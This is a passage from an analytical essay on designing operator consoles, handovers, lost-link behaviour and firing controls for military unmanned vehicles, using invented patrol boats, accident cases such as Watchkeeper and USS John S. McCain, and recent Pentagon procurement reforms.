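Analysts then sort the answers by theme. Three themes matter especially for graduated autonomy: observability (the operator can see what the software is doing), predictability (she can tell what it will do next) and directability (she can redirect or stop it). For each theme, the guide lists general requirements drawn from published research, and the analysts use the interviews to make them specific. In the guide's example, the general requirement that operators can redirect the software becomes two requirements for an automated telescope. The operator must be able to change the scan pattern, and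 to intervene if the telescope starts to close its dome.

Suppose an operator from an earlier trial of the invented boats says, "It stopped near the headland, and I spent a minute waiting for it before I realized it was waiting for me." An analyst would classify that comment under observability. The matching general requirement is for the software to notify people when the level of automation changes, because their responsibilities may change with it. A specific version, which a tester can check with a stopwatch, might read, "When a boat begins to wait for the operator, the console shall show within one second which decision it needs."

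The guide also allows a looser format, the user story, which states who wants what and why. A user story for the boats could be "As an operator, I want to know when a boat is waiting for me so that I don't leave it idle." This format suits a team that releases software every two weeks, but a buyer would find it harder to enforce.

The method has some weaknesses. Interviewees describe the equipment they know, and three of them may never have met the rare failure that matters most. McDermott and colleagues also advise interviewers to reassure people that the software will not replace them. A program office that hopes to cut crew numbers can't honestly say that, and operators who suspect cuts may be less frank about which tasks the software could take over.

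The guide acknowledges that the general requirements can also conflict. One is that software should behave predictably in all circumstances, and another is that it should adjust its actions to the demands on the operator. A boat that takes over steering whenever its operator is busy meets the second requirement but may violate the first. The developer has to choose between them, ideally with the operators who told the stories.

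### Showing the mode and who holds each function

The hypothetical operator learns little from the word "Patrol" beside a boat on the chart unless she remembers all ten rows of the table that defines the mode. Showing every row for every boat would put 40 entries on her screen. A better display would name the mode and list only the functions currently assigned to her, such as "You: identify contacts." The full list could open when she selects the boat.

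The display also has to distinguish what she ordered from what happened. If she selects Manual and the label changes at once, she may start steering before the boat has received the command. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007; there may be a newer edition) calls for systems that change modes "safely and verifiably", and for feedback showing that a command arrived and had the intended effect. The boats' console could show the new mode in outline, and keep the old one visible, until the boat confirms the change. If no confirmation arrives, the console should show "unknown", since either label could be wrong.

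A training mode must never look like a live one. The same guide mentions crews training in the field on a vehicle with loaded weapons. An operator who believes she is in a simulation may press buttons she would otherwise leave alone, so a training mode on the armed boat needs a different screen background as well as a lock on the gun.

Control of a function can also pass between people. The Department of Defense guide distinguishes five levels of authority, from receiving images second-hand to full control of the vehicle, including launch and recovery. Control of a camera or other payload is a separate level, so one person can point a boat's camera while another directs the boat. At a change of watch, each operator may believe that the other is controlling the boat, so the console should show who controls each function and leave control with the outgoing operator until the incoming one accepts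 it.

### Intentions, reasons and confidence

An operator who can see what an unmanned boat is about to do has time to object. The MITRE guide's example is a system that pulls a fighter aircraft up before it hits the ground. Two chevrons on the pilot's display move toward each other, and the aircraft pulls up when their tips touch. The pilot can see how much time remains without having to read any text.

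The console could show each boat's planned move as a line on the chart, with a short label such as "circling to see stern, 40 s". Reasons take longer to read. With the improved console described earlier, two contacts that arrive together take up 110 of the operator's 120 seconds, so a five-second explanation for each would use up the rest. The console should keep the plan in view and show the reason only when she asks or when the software has done something she probably didn't expect.

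Telling the operator what the software left out can be more useful than explaining why it reached its answer. McDermott and colleagues describe a cockpit assistant that recommends a flight path and warns the pilot that it did not consider the wind. Similarly, a boat's label on the display might include the note "no view of deck", so the operator would know where to point the camera.

Confidence is harder to display without misleading the operator. Suppose the software correctly labels 90 percent of attack craft and 90 percent of harmless craft, and that ten craft in every thousand are attackers. It will label nine of the ten attackers correctly, but it will also label 99 of the 990 harmless craft as attackers, so only nine of its 108 attacker labels, or one in twelve, will be right. A display that described the software as "90 percent accurate" would be correct, but many operators would take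 it to mean that a craft labeled as an attacker is probably hostile.

The display could instead show how often the same label has proved correct in similar waters and weather, if the navy has kept a record. Separate figures for different conditions also help. In an invented example in the MITRE guide, a targeting system is 98 percent accurate in dry weather and 93 percent in rain. An operator who saw only an overall figure would not know to look more carefully in rain. The guide tells designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, so a display is working as intended when it makes an operator doubt a weak label.

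### Giving orders by goal

The operator uses a joystick to tell one boat how to move. Many designers of multi-vehicle systems instead let her call a "play", a named pattern of action, as in team sports. She might select a contact and choose "Investigate". The software would then pick a boat, plan its route and point its camera. She could add limits, such as staying 300 yards from the contact or leaving the armed boat where it is.

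Military laboratories in the United States and allied countries tried this approach in a prototype called Advanced IMPACT, which MITRE helped to evaluate in July 2017. When a user called a play, a green bar showed the software's progress and current task, such as retrieving routes. Users could easily pause or cancel a play, and the software rerouted vehicles around newly restricted airspace.

The evaluation also found several gaps. Some plays started automatically and appeared in the list without explanation, so the user had to find out why. When the software couldn't meet a user's preferences, it didn't explain the reason. Moving vehicles between plays took too long. A vehicle whose sensor had failed carried on with its play until the operator noticed.

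That last gap would matter on the invented boats. An operator who steers by hand soon notices a dead camera, but one who has called "Search bay" may see the boat following its lines correctly and assume that it is searching. The display should show progress toward the goal, such as the share of the bay that a working sensor has covered, as well as progress along the route.

The operator also can't tell from a play's name how it will affect other tasks. If "Investigate" sends the nearest boat, the harbor mouth may go unwatched. Before she confirms the play, the console could show the proposed boat, its arrival time and the area it will leave uncovered. She might skip this preview for an urgent contact, provided she can cancel the play as quickly as she started it.

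### Warning early enough for a handover

A handover takes longer than pressing a button. Suppose a boat is approaching fishing nets that its software can't steer through, so the operator has to take control. She needs 10 seconds to notice the alert, 20 to leave her current task, 25 to work out what the boat is doing, and 15 to decide what to do and take over. The boat then takes 20 seconds to respond, so the handover in this invented example takes 90 seconds.

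At 20 knots, the boat covers half a nautical mile in those 90 seconds. If its camera can detect nets at only a fifth of a nautical mile, the operator gets 36 seconds' warning, and changing the alarm tone won't lengthen it. The developer must either make the boat stop by itself and then signal the operator for help, or limit it to 8 knots wherever nets are common, so that it takes 90 seconds to reach a net after detecting it.

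MITRE's general requirement is to alert people early enough for them to intervene effectively. A developer can make that testable by comparing the warning time with the takeover time for every handover in the design. If the warning time can't exceed the slowest reasonable takeover time, the vehicle has to reach a safe condition without the operator. The 90-second takeover time should come from trials with tired operators who are busy with another boat, because warnings based on an average from rested volunteers would come too late for many real handovers.

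Early alerts interrupt other work and are more often unnecessary. McDermott and colleagues want software to determine when it can interrupt. For example, an assistant would report a missed step in a life-critical procedure at once, but hold routine sensor updates for two minutes until the procedure is finished. For the boats, a low-fuel notice can wait while the operator studies a contact, but an alert about nets ahead can wait only if the boat has already stopped.

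### Stopping, overriding and firing

An operator who wants to "stop" an armed boat may mean to halt it, cancel its play, steer it manually or lock its gun. A single button for all four would be easy to find, but it could leave the boat motionless in front of a tanker. According to the Department of Defense guide, there should be a way to abort an operation and return to a safe state "if possible", and the safe state depends on what the system is doing. Each kind of stop therefore needs its own control, and the one that locks the gun should work in every mode with a single press.

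Firing should take more steps than stopping. The same guide calls for at least two separate messages in the right sequence, each from a separate action, and says that both should not originate on the vehicle that carries the weapon. On the invented boat, the officer could first select the craft and then authorize fire with a different control. This would guard against a slip of the hand or a stray signal, but not against selecting the wrong craft.

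The two-message rule also has a gap, because two messages from a computer could satisfy it. Both messages must come from an "authorized entity", which the guide defines broadly enough to include a machine, to allow for systems that control other systems. A requirement for the armed boat should say that a person performs both actions.

An override can also give crews less control than they expect. According to the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the computer on Watchkeeper, a British Army surveillance drone built by Thales, has full authority over the flying controls, and the crew can influence them only by sending commands. The computer automates routine tasks from engine start to engine shutdown, including takeoff and landing. If a landing goes wrong, the crew can't fly the aircraft down by hand and must know how the software will respond to a new command.

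The army lost four Watchkeeper aircraft in less than three years. The first crashed at West Wales Airport in October 2014, as the *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) records. The second crashed in November 2015 while trying to land at Boscombe Down. The panel investigating it had orders to look for similarities with the first crash and check whether crews had enough information to handle emergencies. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability ‘not true’* attributes two crashes to bad weather and software flaws. The head of the Defence Safety Authority concluded that Watchkeeper should no longer be considered an all-weather system, although the army and Thales had described it as one.

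Two more aircraft were lost over Cardigan Bay in early 2017. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) covers the February accident, and the authority's second inquiry (2019) covers the March one. Janes reports that the inquiries revealed shortfalls in the flight-control system and in cold-weather operation. Lieutenant General Richard Felton, the authority's former director general, criticized Thales and the Ministry of Defence for not fully understanding how the aircraft worked and for using simulation too little. He also said they had given crews "a disproportionate level of complexity".

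A better screen could not have fixed the cold-weather problems or the faulty software, but Felton's complaint about complexity does concern the crew. People who can send only indirect commands need to understand accurately what the software will do with those commands. If the manufacturer and the ministry lacked that understanding, they could hardly have taught it. For the boats, the developer could list the commands that still work in each automated phase, show only those on the console, and let operators practise them in a simulator with simulated sensor failures.

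### Deciding in advance what happens when the link fails

The 2007 safety guide states that a vehicle that unexpectedly loses its command link should move to a "pre-determined" and "expected" state. The lost-link routes at Nogales were pre-determined but not expected. A contractor had programmed them, but the NTSB found that pilots didn't know the initial path the aircraft would take.

One pilot had entered an altitude at takeoff and not raised it when the aircraft moved to an area that required a higher one. If the link had failed, the aircraft could have flown below its protected airspace. It would also have been less likely to regain contact, because line of sight improves with height. Border Protection had changed some routes without telling air traffic control.

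The routes also had no safe end point, so an aircraft that never regained contact would circle until it ran out of fuel and crash somewhere along the route. The planners had no standard method for keeping the routes away from people and property. The NTSB recommended routes that minimize the danger to people on the ground, give the best chance of regaining the link and, if that fails, lead to a safe crash zone. It also wanted pilots to learn what the aircraft would do on these routes.

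For the invented boats, the developer and the navy first have to decide how long a boat should wait after losing its link before it turns back. A boat that turns back after every three-second dropout will never finish a search, but one that waits five minutes at 30 knots travels two and a half miles with nobody watching. They must also choose the boat's route and where it finally stops, which should be clear of shipping lanes and hard for an enemy to reach. The console should show each boat's current lost-link route before the link fails, and prompt the operator to review it when she assigns a new search area.

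The lost-link plan also has to work when something else has failed. At Nogales, the aircraft began its lost-link route, but without an engine it couldn't stay high enough to regain the link. If Watchkeeper loses satellite navigation, it can calculate its position from its data link. If it loses both, it has to estimate its position from its last known location and its own motion sensors. A boat that did this in an unknown one-knot current would be a nautical mile off its estimated position after an hour. A boat's lost-link route should therefore leave more room around shoals than an ordinary route.

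Losing contact gradually is easier to manage than losing it suddenly. McDermott and colleagues suggest warning the operator when a link starts to weaken, showing where the vehicle is likely to be, and estimating when contact will return. They also advise against having the system reboot when the link comes back. When an armed boat regains contact, it should report its mode, position and faults, and continue its lost-link plan until the operator gives a new order. Its gun should stay locked until an officer selects a target again.

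### A list of pros and cons before firing

Galdorisi proposes that before an armed vehicle fires, it should give its operator a "pros and cons" decision matrix about what firing might entail. He believes this would get the balance between autonomy and human control "just right", but he doesn't specify the matrix's contents or cite a trial. The table lists suggested entries for the invented armed boat and how each could mislead the officer who authorizes fire.

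| Entry | Why the officer needs it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Signs that the craft is hostile, with their source and age | To judge the strength of the case | Speed, course and closing distance look like three reasons, but all come from one radar track |
| Signs that it is harmless | To correct a first impression | The list may be short only because the software can't recognize nets or children |
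| People and vessels that the gun might hit | To judge the harm | A blank may look like "none" when it means "not checked" |
| Time left, and what waiting would reveal | To decide whether to wait | A countdown may push the officer toward firing |
| Other options, such as a warning or a change of course | To avoid a choice between firing and doing nothing | The software may list only options that it can carry out |

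The biggest weakness is that the same software would label the craft and write the list, so if the label is wrong, the listed reasons are likely to support the mistake. For the British Tornado in 2003, the list would presumably have included the match with the missile criteria but not how unlikely such a missile was in Iraq.

A list also makes a judgment look like arithmetic. Five pros and two cons may seem to favor firing, even if one of the cons is that children are aboard. A total score would make this worse. Reading the list also takes time. At three seconds an entry, the five entries in the table take 15 seconds, which is all the spare time in the 60-second veto mode described earlier.

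The idea still has some value. McDermott and colleagues recommend software that suggests other possibilities as a person's analysis develops, and a good list could do that. It would work best while the officer is still selecting a target, before a countdown starts. It should put the strongest reason against firing first, mark missing information as "not checked" and give no total. Trials should test whether officers make fewer mistakes with the list, and should include cases where the list is wrong.

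### The handover screen for the patrol boats

Suppose the third of the four invented boats is searching in Patrol mode when its radar begins to fail. The software will soon switch it to Assisted mode, which gives the operator more to do. On the chart that fills most of her screen, the boat's symbol starts to pulse, and she hears a two-note tone reserved for handovers. A solid line shows where the boat is going, and a dotted line shows where it will go if it loses its link.

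A panel opens beside the chart without covering the other boats. Its first line reads "Boat 3: Patrol to Assisted in 90 s, radar failing". Below it are the functions that are about to change: "You will approve search routes, approve approaches, select contacts for the camera, and identify them without a suggested label." Another line shows what stays the same: "Boat keeps steering, using camera only." The last line shows what is still unresolved, here one unidentified craft two miles to the north, with the latest picture of it and the picture's age.

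The operator has three buttons: "Accept now", "Hold position" and "Pass to second operator". When she presses one, the panel shows "sent" until the boat confirms the change, then shows the new mode. The button that locks the armed boat's gun has its own place at the edge of the console and has no other function.

If she doesn't answer within 90 seconds, the third boat switches to Assisted mode, slows down and holds position clear of the shipping lane, and the alert goes to the officer of the watch. If another boat reports a fast craft heading for the ship during that time, that alert moves to the top of her list because the approaching craft needs a response sooner than the third boat does.

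## Why answering a procurement request is not enough

A company that wants to sell the invented patrol boats begins with the navy's request for proposals. Suppose the request calls for a range of 200 nautical miles, a top speed of 30 knots, a radar that can detect a six-meter craft at five nautical miles, and "a console from which one operator can control four boats". A bidder could meet every line and still deliver a console that overwhelms the operator as soon as two contacts arrive together. The argument that developers should do more than the request asks has five premises:

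1. Requests tend to describe the vehicle, although performance depends on its software and the people who run it.
2. Buyers often know the result they want but not the technology or degree of autonomy that would produce it.
3. If the contract does not cite human engineering, the developer may not do it.
4. Correcting a design late costs more than correcting it early.
5. A product can meet every specification and still fail its crew.

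Some of these have much better support than others, and a company could accept all five and still lose money by acting on them.

### What requests leave open

In its 2012 report on autonomy, quoted by Galdorisi, the Defense Science Board urged developers of unmanned systems to move away from a "hardware-oriented, vehicle-centric" process and put software first. It added that poor design often makes it harder for operators to work with their machines. Galdorisi noticed the same bias toward hardware at industry conferences, where exhibitors focused almost entirely on the vehicle.

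These are the impressions of experienced observers, and neither is backed by a count of actual requests. The Pentagon's old requirements manual did cover HSI. The Department of Defense's *Defense Acquisition System / AAF / JCIDS*, a one-page summary, quotes the 2021 edition, which listed HSI among "other system attributes" if it had a major effect on how well a system worked. Only safety, force protection and survivability fed into a key performance parameter, the kind of requirement that is most important for a program to meet. The demands of a console could therefore be included in the requirements but rank below the vehicle's speed.

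In the invented request, three of the four lines describe the boat and its radar. The fourth mentions the operator, but it doesn't define "can control" by a task, time limit or error rate. A demonstration with four boats in an empty bay would satisfy that line.

The premise about buyers also comes from Galdorisi, who writes that the military knows what it wants to achieve, but often not which technologies or capabilities would give it the right balance of autonomy and human interaction. The invented navy wants to know what is moving along its coast at night. It asked for four boats because the ship's deck has room for four, and for one operator because the ship has one spare bunk. Nobody checked whether one operator could manage four boats. A bidder who treats both numbers as settled will automate more functions until one operator seems to be enough, so whether a person or the software identifies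 contacts will depend on deck space.

A navy replacing a boat it has used for ten years probably knows which tasks its operators want to keep, so the premise doesn't hold for every purchase. Developers may also be as unsure as their customers. Galdorisi concludes that troops want machines that assist them, partly because a newspaper reported that drivers preferred partly automated cars to driverless ones. That report is weak evidence about what an operator controlling four boats wants. If neither side knows the right degree of autonomy, the contract has to leave time and money to find out.

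### Human engineering that nobody ordered

MIL-STD-46855A binds a company only if the contract requires it. If the contract omits it, a developer working for a fixed price generally has no duty to analyze the operator's tasks, and a manager looking for savings is likely to skip that work. HFES recommends that the Pentagon require HSI processes and standards in every acquisition program, which suggests that program offices don't always do so.

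Still, a developer may do the work without an order, and the Department of Defense expressly allows companies to use the standard for in-house projects. A company that hopes for repeat orders, or has seen a rival's console fail in front of sailors, has its own reasons to do so.

Citing the standard doesn't guarantee a good console. The Department of Defense promises buyers that compliance will give them management control over the human engineering effort, but a well-managed effort can still lead to a poor design if nobody acts on its findings. Citing the standard probably matters most for dull work with no immediate reward, such as keeping design and test records.

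### The price of fixing it later

Gary Gomez, in *One way to improve defense acquisitions*, warns that a program without HSI will probably either need extra time and money for redesign or burden its crews with workarounds. He gives no figures to support this.

NASA engineers have estimated how the cost of correcting a requirements error changes over the life of a space system. In *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004) set that cost at one unit if the team catches the error while writing the requirements. They estimated 3 to 8 units during design, 21 to 78 during integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 once the system is in operation. For *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2017) looked for the same pattern in 171 software projects but found no consistent rise in the effort needed to fix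 late problems.

The two findings are compatible if the penalty depends on what has to change. On the invented boats, reordering the alert list might take a programmer a week whether it is done before or after delivery. Adding a second screen during design means changing a drawing, but adding it after delivery means cutting into the consoles of every boat in the class. Much of human engineering falls between these two cases, because a software change that is easy to program can still require new manuals and retraining for every operator.

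A program office can work out when early study pays for itself. Let F be the cost of an early fix, k the number of times more that a late fix costs, S the cost of the study, and p the chance that it reveals a flaw the program would otherwise find late. The study saves money on average if

p(k − 1)F > S

Suppose a three-week trial of the boats' console costs $300,000, has an even chance of revealing such a flaw, and the early fix costs $100,000. The trial saves money only if the late fix would cost more than seven times as much as the early one. At the bottom of NASA's range for integration and testing, k is 21 and the expected saving is $1 million before subtracting the cost of the trial. If k is close to 1, as the software projects suggest, the trial loses money. The navy might still want it, because the formula leaves out how the flaw affects the crew until it is fixed.

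### The Comanche figures

HFES states that HSI reduces the total cost of systems. The figures that advocates quote most often come from the Comanche, a crewed scout helicopter that the US Army began developing in the 1980s. Harold Booher's *Handbook of Human Systems Integration* (2003) reports that the Army spent about $75 million on MANPRINT, its HSI program, and estimated that this would avoid about $3.3 billion in manpower, training, safety and related costs, a return of roughly 44 to 1. The Army also expected to prevent 91 deaths and 116 disabling injuries.

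The Army canceled the Comanche in February 2004, after spending almost $7 billion and before any unit had received one, so it never realized any of those savings from operating a fleet. The $3.3 billion was a forecast of the difference in cost between the planned helicopter and a hypothetical one that the same engineers would have designed without MANPRINT. Nobody can check that forecast, because the second helicopter never existed, and good engineers would presumably have made some of the improvements anyway.

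The ratio also compares money spent early with money saved much later. Suppose the savings came in equal parts over 20 years, starting in the eleventh year after the spending. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the $3.3 billion would have been worth about $1.26 billion when the Army spent the $75 million, which reduces the return to about 17 to 1 even if the forecast is accurate. Published cases also favor successes, because an HSI office has little reason to publicize a program on which it spent a lot and changed nothing.

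A smaller claim from the same program is more credible because it is easy to check. Mechanics could do routine maintenance on the Comanche's T800 engine with six hand tools. A version of the engine entered service on other helicopters, including the British Wildcat. A company trying to persuade a buyer would do better to cite a result like this than a 44-to-1 return. For the boats, it could show that operators using its console identify two contacts in 110 seconds instead of 180.

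### Ten deaths on a ship with working steering

To support the last premise, we need cases in which the equipment worked but the crew still could not cope. Two US Navy examples come close, though both involve crewed ships and are more about consoles and crew size than autonomy.

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the crowded Singapore Strait. According to a ProPublica investigation that gCaptain republished, technicians had replaced the ship's traditional steering controls with touch screens a year earlier. The new system was supposed to save money by letting fewer sailors steer the ship. The captain, a 19-year veteran, had trouble with it almost from the start, and a sailor who steered with it said he had no idea what many of its functions did.

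One sailor was controlling both steering and speed that morning. In *The Blame Root Cause*, Mark Paradies (2019) describes how the captain tried to lighten the sailor's load by moving speed control to a second sailor at the next station, the lee helm. During the transfer, one of them accidentally sent steering there too. The helmsman found that his wheel did nothing and reported a loss of steering.

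No equipment had broken. According to the safety board's 27 findings, reprinted in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*, the controls for the two propellers were not linked, so when the second sailor tried to slow the ship, he slowed only one propeller. The uneven thrust tightened a turn to port that had already begun, and the destroyer swung into the tanker's path. Ten sailors died, 48 were injured, and the destroyer suffered more than $100 million in damage.

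Pressing the emergency button would have returned steering to the helmsman and probably prevented the collision. According to Paradies, several sailors thought the button sent control to a compartment at the stern. The officer of the deck thought it only selected the manual mode that the ship was already in, so she skipped that step.

The choice of mode mattered because, in backup manual mode, another station could take the steering without the helmsman's agreement. The handover rule proposed earlier for the boats keeps control with one person until another accepts it. It would not have prevented this by itself, because a sailor at the lee helm could accept steering without meaning to. The outgoing helmsman would also have to confirm the transfer.

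NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* found that the design of the screens made the operators' errors more likely, but it gives the probable cause as weak Navy oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The written procedures didn't explain how to transfer control between stations, and the watchstanders were acutely tired. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S McCain Collision* also stresses training, procedures and oversight. Better training would have helped, but it would have had to cover several versions of the controls, because the consoles and software varied from ship to ship, as ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* notes.

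The collision is evidence that a system can work exactly as its builders made it, enter service and still mislead its crew. It is weaker evidence that a product can meet every specification and still fail. Paradies, whose company sells a method for investigating accidents, reports that the board found that the propulsion controls and the menus for transferring steering did not comply with the Pentagon's human factors standards. If the contract required compliance, the Navy accepted equipment that fell short of its specification.

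In 2019 the Navy decided to replace the touch-screen controls on its destroyers with mechanical ones, starting in summer 2020, according to Professional Mariner. The NTSB also recommended applying a human engineering standard for ships, ASTM F1166, when the Navy modernizes complex systems such as steering. With $100 million of damage at stake, a $3 million redesign would have paid for itself by cutting the chance of one such collision by three percentage points, even without counting the deaths.

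### A ship that met its crew limit

The Littoral Combat Ship, a small and fast US warship, fits the premise more closely. Galdorisi cites a 2003 GAO report that called the crew the largest single cost over a ship's life, and the Navy made a small crew one of the ship's requirements. It set a limit of 50 core sailors and a goal of 15, and planned for 40. Other sailors came aboard to run the mission equipment, and contractors did much of the maintenance.

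The first ship of the class, USS Freedom, deployed to Singapore in 2013 with ten extra sailors, which brought its core crew to the limit of 50. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014) found that the sailors still averaged about six hours of sleep a day, against a Navy standard of eight, and that sailors in some departments got less. In 2016, after breakdowns on several ships of the class, the Navy merged the core and mission crews into a single crew of 70.

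The deployed ship met its crew-size requirement but exhausted its crew. A limit on headcount does not limit workload, and it gives designers an incentive to leave tasks out of the count. The invented navy made the same mistake when it required "one operator for four boats". It could have required the operator to meet the two-contact time limit at the end of a four-hour watch, and set the number of boats accordingly.

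Small crews were only part of the problem. Unreliable machinery and reliance on contractors added to the work, and the Navy blamed at least one of the breakdowns on sailors who had not followed procedure. The McCain's watchstanders were also exhausted, even though the ship had a crew of 280.

### The bidder's side

A company's sales staff could accept all of this and still refuse to add human engineering to a bid. US law requires agencies to judge competing bids only on the factors that the solicitation announces. Suppose one company offers the hypothetical boats for $40 million and another offers them for $42 million because it spends an extra $2 million on task analysis and operator trials. If the navy compares only range, speed, detection and price, the second company loses and sailors don't get its better console. The winner, which did less for the operator, also gains experience that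 helps it win the next contract.

Officials also have good reasons to resist changes to the requirement. They answer to elected leaders for what they buy, and they may know things about the mission that they can't tell a bidder. A company that redefines the job may be looking for extra sales, and officials can't easily tell a sincere warning that four boats need two operators from an attempt to sell a second console. Some unrequested features would also let the developer make policy decisions that belong to the navy, such as whether a boat may approach a fishing vessel.

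Advocates of speed complain instead that early analysis is mostly guesswork. A developer's first estimates for the two-minute contact task might be badly wrong, and a week with ten sailors and a rough console could correct them faster than months of study. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth drew a similar lesson from Ukraine about the value of a system built to adapt. A new weapon system takes 12 years on average, so a careful analysis from the first year may describe a threat that no longer exists by the last.

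This complaint is largely right for cheap equipment that its makers revise every few weeks, but it is weaker for rare failures. Suppose the boats' handover screen misleads the operator once in every 500 handovers. A trial with 40 handovers has about an 8 percent chance of revealing the fault, and raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 1,500 handovers. An analyst who asks what happens when a radar fails during a handover can find the fault on paper in an afternoon. Analysis also helps identify which situations to stage in a trial, so a program that skips it to save time may test its four boats in an empty bay and miss those situations.

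### Getting the work into the bid

The easiest remedy is for the company to ask questions before the navy issues its final request, while the wording can still change. The table lists some questions for the invented boats.

| Question to the navy | What the bidder can do without an answer |
|---|---|
| Which sailors will run the console, and what other duties will they have on watch? | Describe the assumed operator in the bid and run trials with similar people |
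| How many contacts must one operator handle at once, and how fast? | Propose a figure, with evidence |
| Are four boats and one operator fixed? | Offer a second price for three boats or two operators |
| Which functions must always stay with a person? | Ask for early legal and ethical advice before designing the modes |
| What should a boat do after it loses its link? | Price two fallbacks and explain how they differ |
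| How will the navy judge the console when it compares bids? | Assume it won't, and price extra human engineering separately |

Asking the government leaves the decision with it, which resolves most of the concern about who owns the requirement. But the company may lose an advantage, because officials normally share any answer that affects the bids with every bidder, and a good question may alert a rival to a problem it had missed. Under the option in the last row, the company can bid $40 million for what the navy requested and list the $2 million of extra work separately, so that the extra work doesn't make it lose on price.

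The navy can do more than any bidder. Gomez wants the government to evaluate bids partly on HSI, and adds that the desire for more functions often overshadows HSI. Suppose the navy gives 60 points for price and 40 for a trial in which sailors use each company's console to identify two contacts in two minutes. The cheaper bid earns all 60 points for price, and the more expensive one earns about 57. Sailors succeed in six of 12 runs on the cheaper company's console and ten of 12 on the other, which adds 20 and 33 points. The more expensive bid therefore wins by about 90 to 80.

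Points for a written plan would be easier to award, but they would favor the company with the best writers. A trial can also mislead, because luck alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in five if the two consoles were equally good. The navy needs more than 12 runs, and it should have the same sailors use both consoles, with half of them starting on each.

A small company may not be able to afford a working console before it has a contract. The navy could pay two finalists to build simulations and choose between them after sailors have used both. This costs more at first. Companies will also polish whatever they expect the sailors to try, so the navy should keep some test situations secret.

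Operator trials are useful only if the winning contractor can afford to act on the results. A contract could include two priced options for redesign, say $500,000 each, after trials at six and twelve months, and the navy would pay only for the ones it used. Under the fixed-price contracts that became the federal default in 2026, such options mean the two sides don't have to renegotiate for each change. But they don't guarantee the changes, because a program office that runs short of money can let both options lapse.

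### Requirements after JCIDS

Several of these remedies depend on purchasing rules that changed in 2025 and 2026. Under the old Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the services wrote long justifications for new programs and sent them through layers of approval at the Joint Staff, according to Inside Government Contracts' *JCIDS Rewired* (2025). On 20 August 2025, Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered an end to JCIDS. Responsibility for requirements returned to the services after 22 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*.

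The analyst Bill Greenwalt (2025) welcomed the decision and compared its likely effect to that of the 1986 law that reorganized the US military command. A service official quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025) was less sure, and asked, "Are we moving faster in the right direction?"

*Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, a version of the order dated 7 November 2025 from the Office of the Secretary of War, sets out the replacement. Each year, a council of senior officers ranks the forces' main operational problems. A new engineering office then shares suitable versions of those problems with industry and organizes experiments to test possible solutions. For joint problems, at least, this process reflects the premise that buyers know the result they want but not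 how to achieve it. A company told that the forces can't see small craft at night can ask who will watch the screens before anyone has written a request for four boats.

Other parts of the order could work against the crew. Feinberg told the services to give buyers more freedom to trade performance for speed or lower cost, and to remove reviews and documents that add little value. A hurried official could decide that a task analysis is one of those documents. The order also had the Joint Staff rescind the JCIDS manuals, including the one that listed HSI among the system attributes. The duty to plan for the crew remains, because Instruction 5000.95 on HSI is a separate document. But each service now has more say over whether a human requirement appears in its own documents, and over how easily that requirement can be checked.

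### Fly-offs and the new drone office

The Pentagon comes closest to letting trials decide its purchases when it buys small drones. Its Drone Dominance Program, which opened in late 2025, buys one-way attack drones after trials in which military operators fly the competing aircraft. It invited 25 companies to the first round, held at Fort Benning in February 2026. Hands-on trials give a company a reason to make its controls easy to learn, even if the procurement request never mentions human engineering.

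The program also planned to cut the price from about $5,000 a drone in the first phase to about $2,300 in the last. Some of that saving could come from spending less on the controller and training material. Each drone flies only once, but the soldier keeps the controller, so a poor controller causes trouble long after the first drones are used up. A fly-off on a range also can't show how a tired soldier copes with jamming in the third week of an operation unless the organizers simulate those conditions.

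In June 2026 Hegseth put most unmanned systems under one portfolio manager, who reports to Feinberg. The manager's office covers unmanned boats, ground robots, small drones and the software that guides them, while the largest programs stay with the services. The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Puts All Drone Programs Under One Office, Except Navy's MUSV* notes that the Navy keeps its medium unmanned surface vessel, a ship-sized drone. If the invented patrol boats were American, they would probably belong to the new office.

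Military Times' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026) reports that the manager can decide whether a program advances, order the services to shift money between programs, and stop any system from reaching the field. One official could therefore hold back a console that sailors can't use, pay for its redesign, and make HSI a factor in every competition. The manager must also enforce joint technical standards, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Creates New Pentagon Role to Oversee Military Drone Programs*. If those standards covered how consoles show modes and lost links, they would spare sailors who change boats from having to learn a new set of signals, a problem the McCain's sister ships illustrate.

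It is uncertain whether the manager will use the powers this way. Hegseth created the office to field drones faster, and the early deadlines that MeriTalk lists concern staffing, organization, an inventory of drone programs and plans for the office's work. Military Times reports that Hegseth also cut the civilian staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office from 126 to 30 in 2025. GAO later found that the testing office was monitoring only 15 of about 110 active programs on one fast-track route. Developers can therefore no longer count on government testers to find problems that their own engineers missed.

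The Navy made a similar change in August 2026. Seapower's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026) describes a single manager for robotic and autonomous systems who brings together requirements, development and purchasing. The Navy is considering moving the manager's staff out of Washington to be closer to the fleet. That would make it easier for a developer to observe a night watch aboard a ship, provided the sailors have time.

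### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of unmanned systems across the forces. Each service will also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The project building the command will use what Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition", which brings operators together with entrepreneurs and moves spending decisions closer to frontline units.

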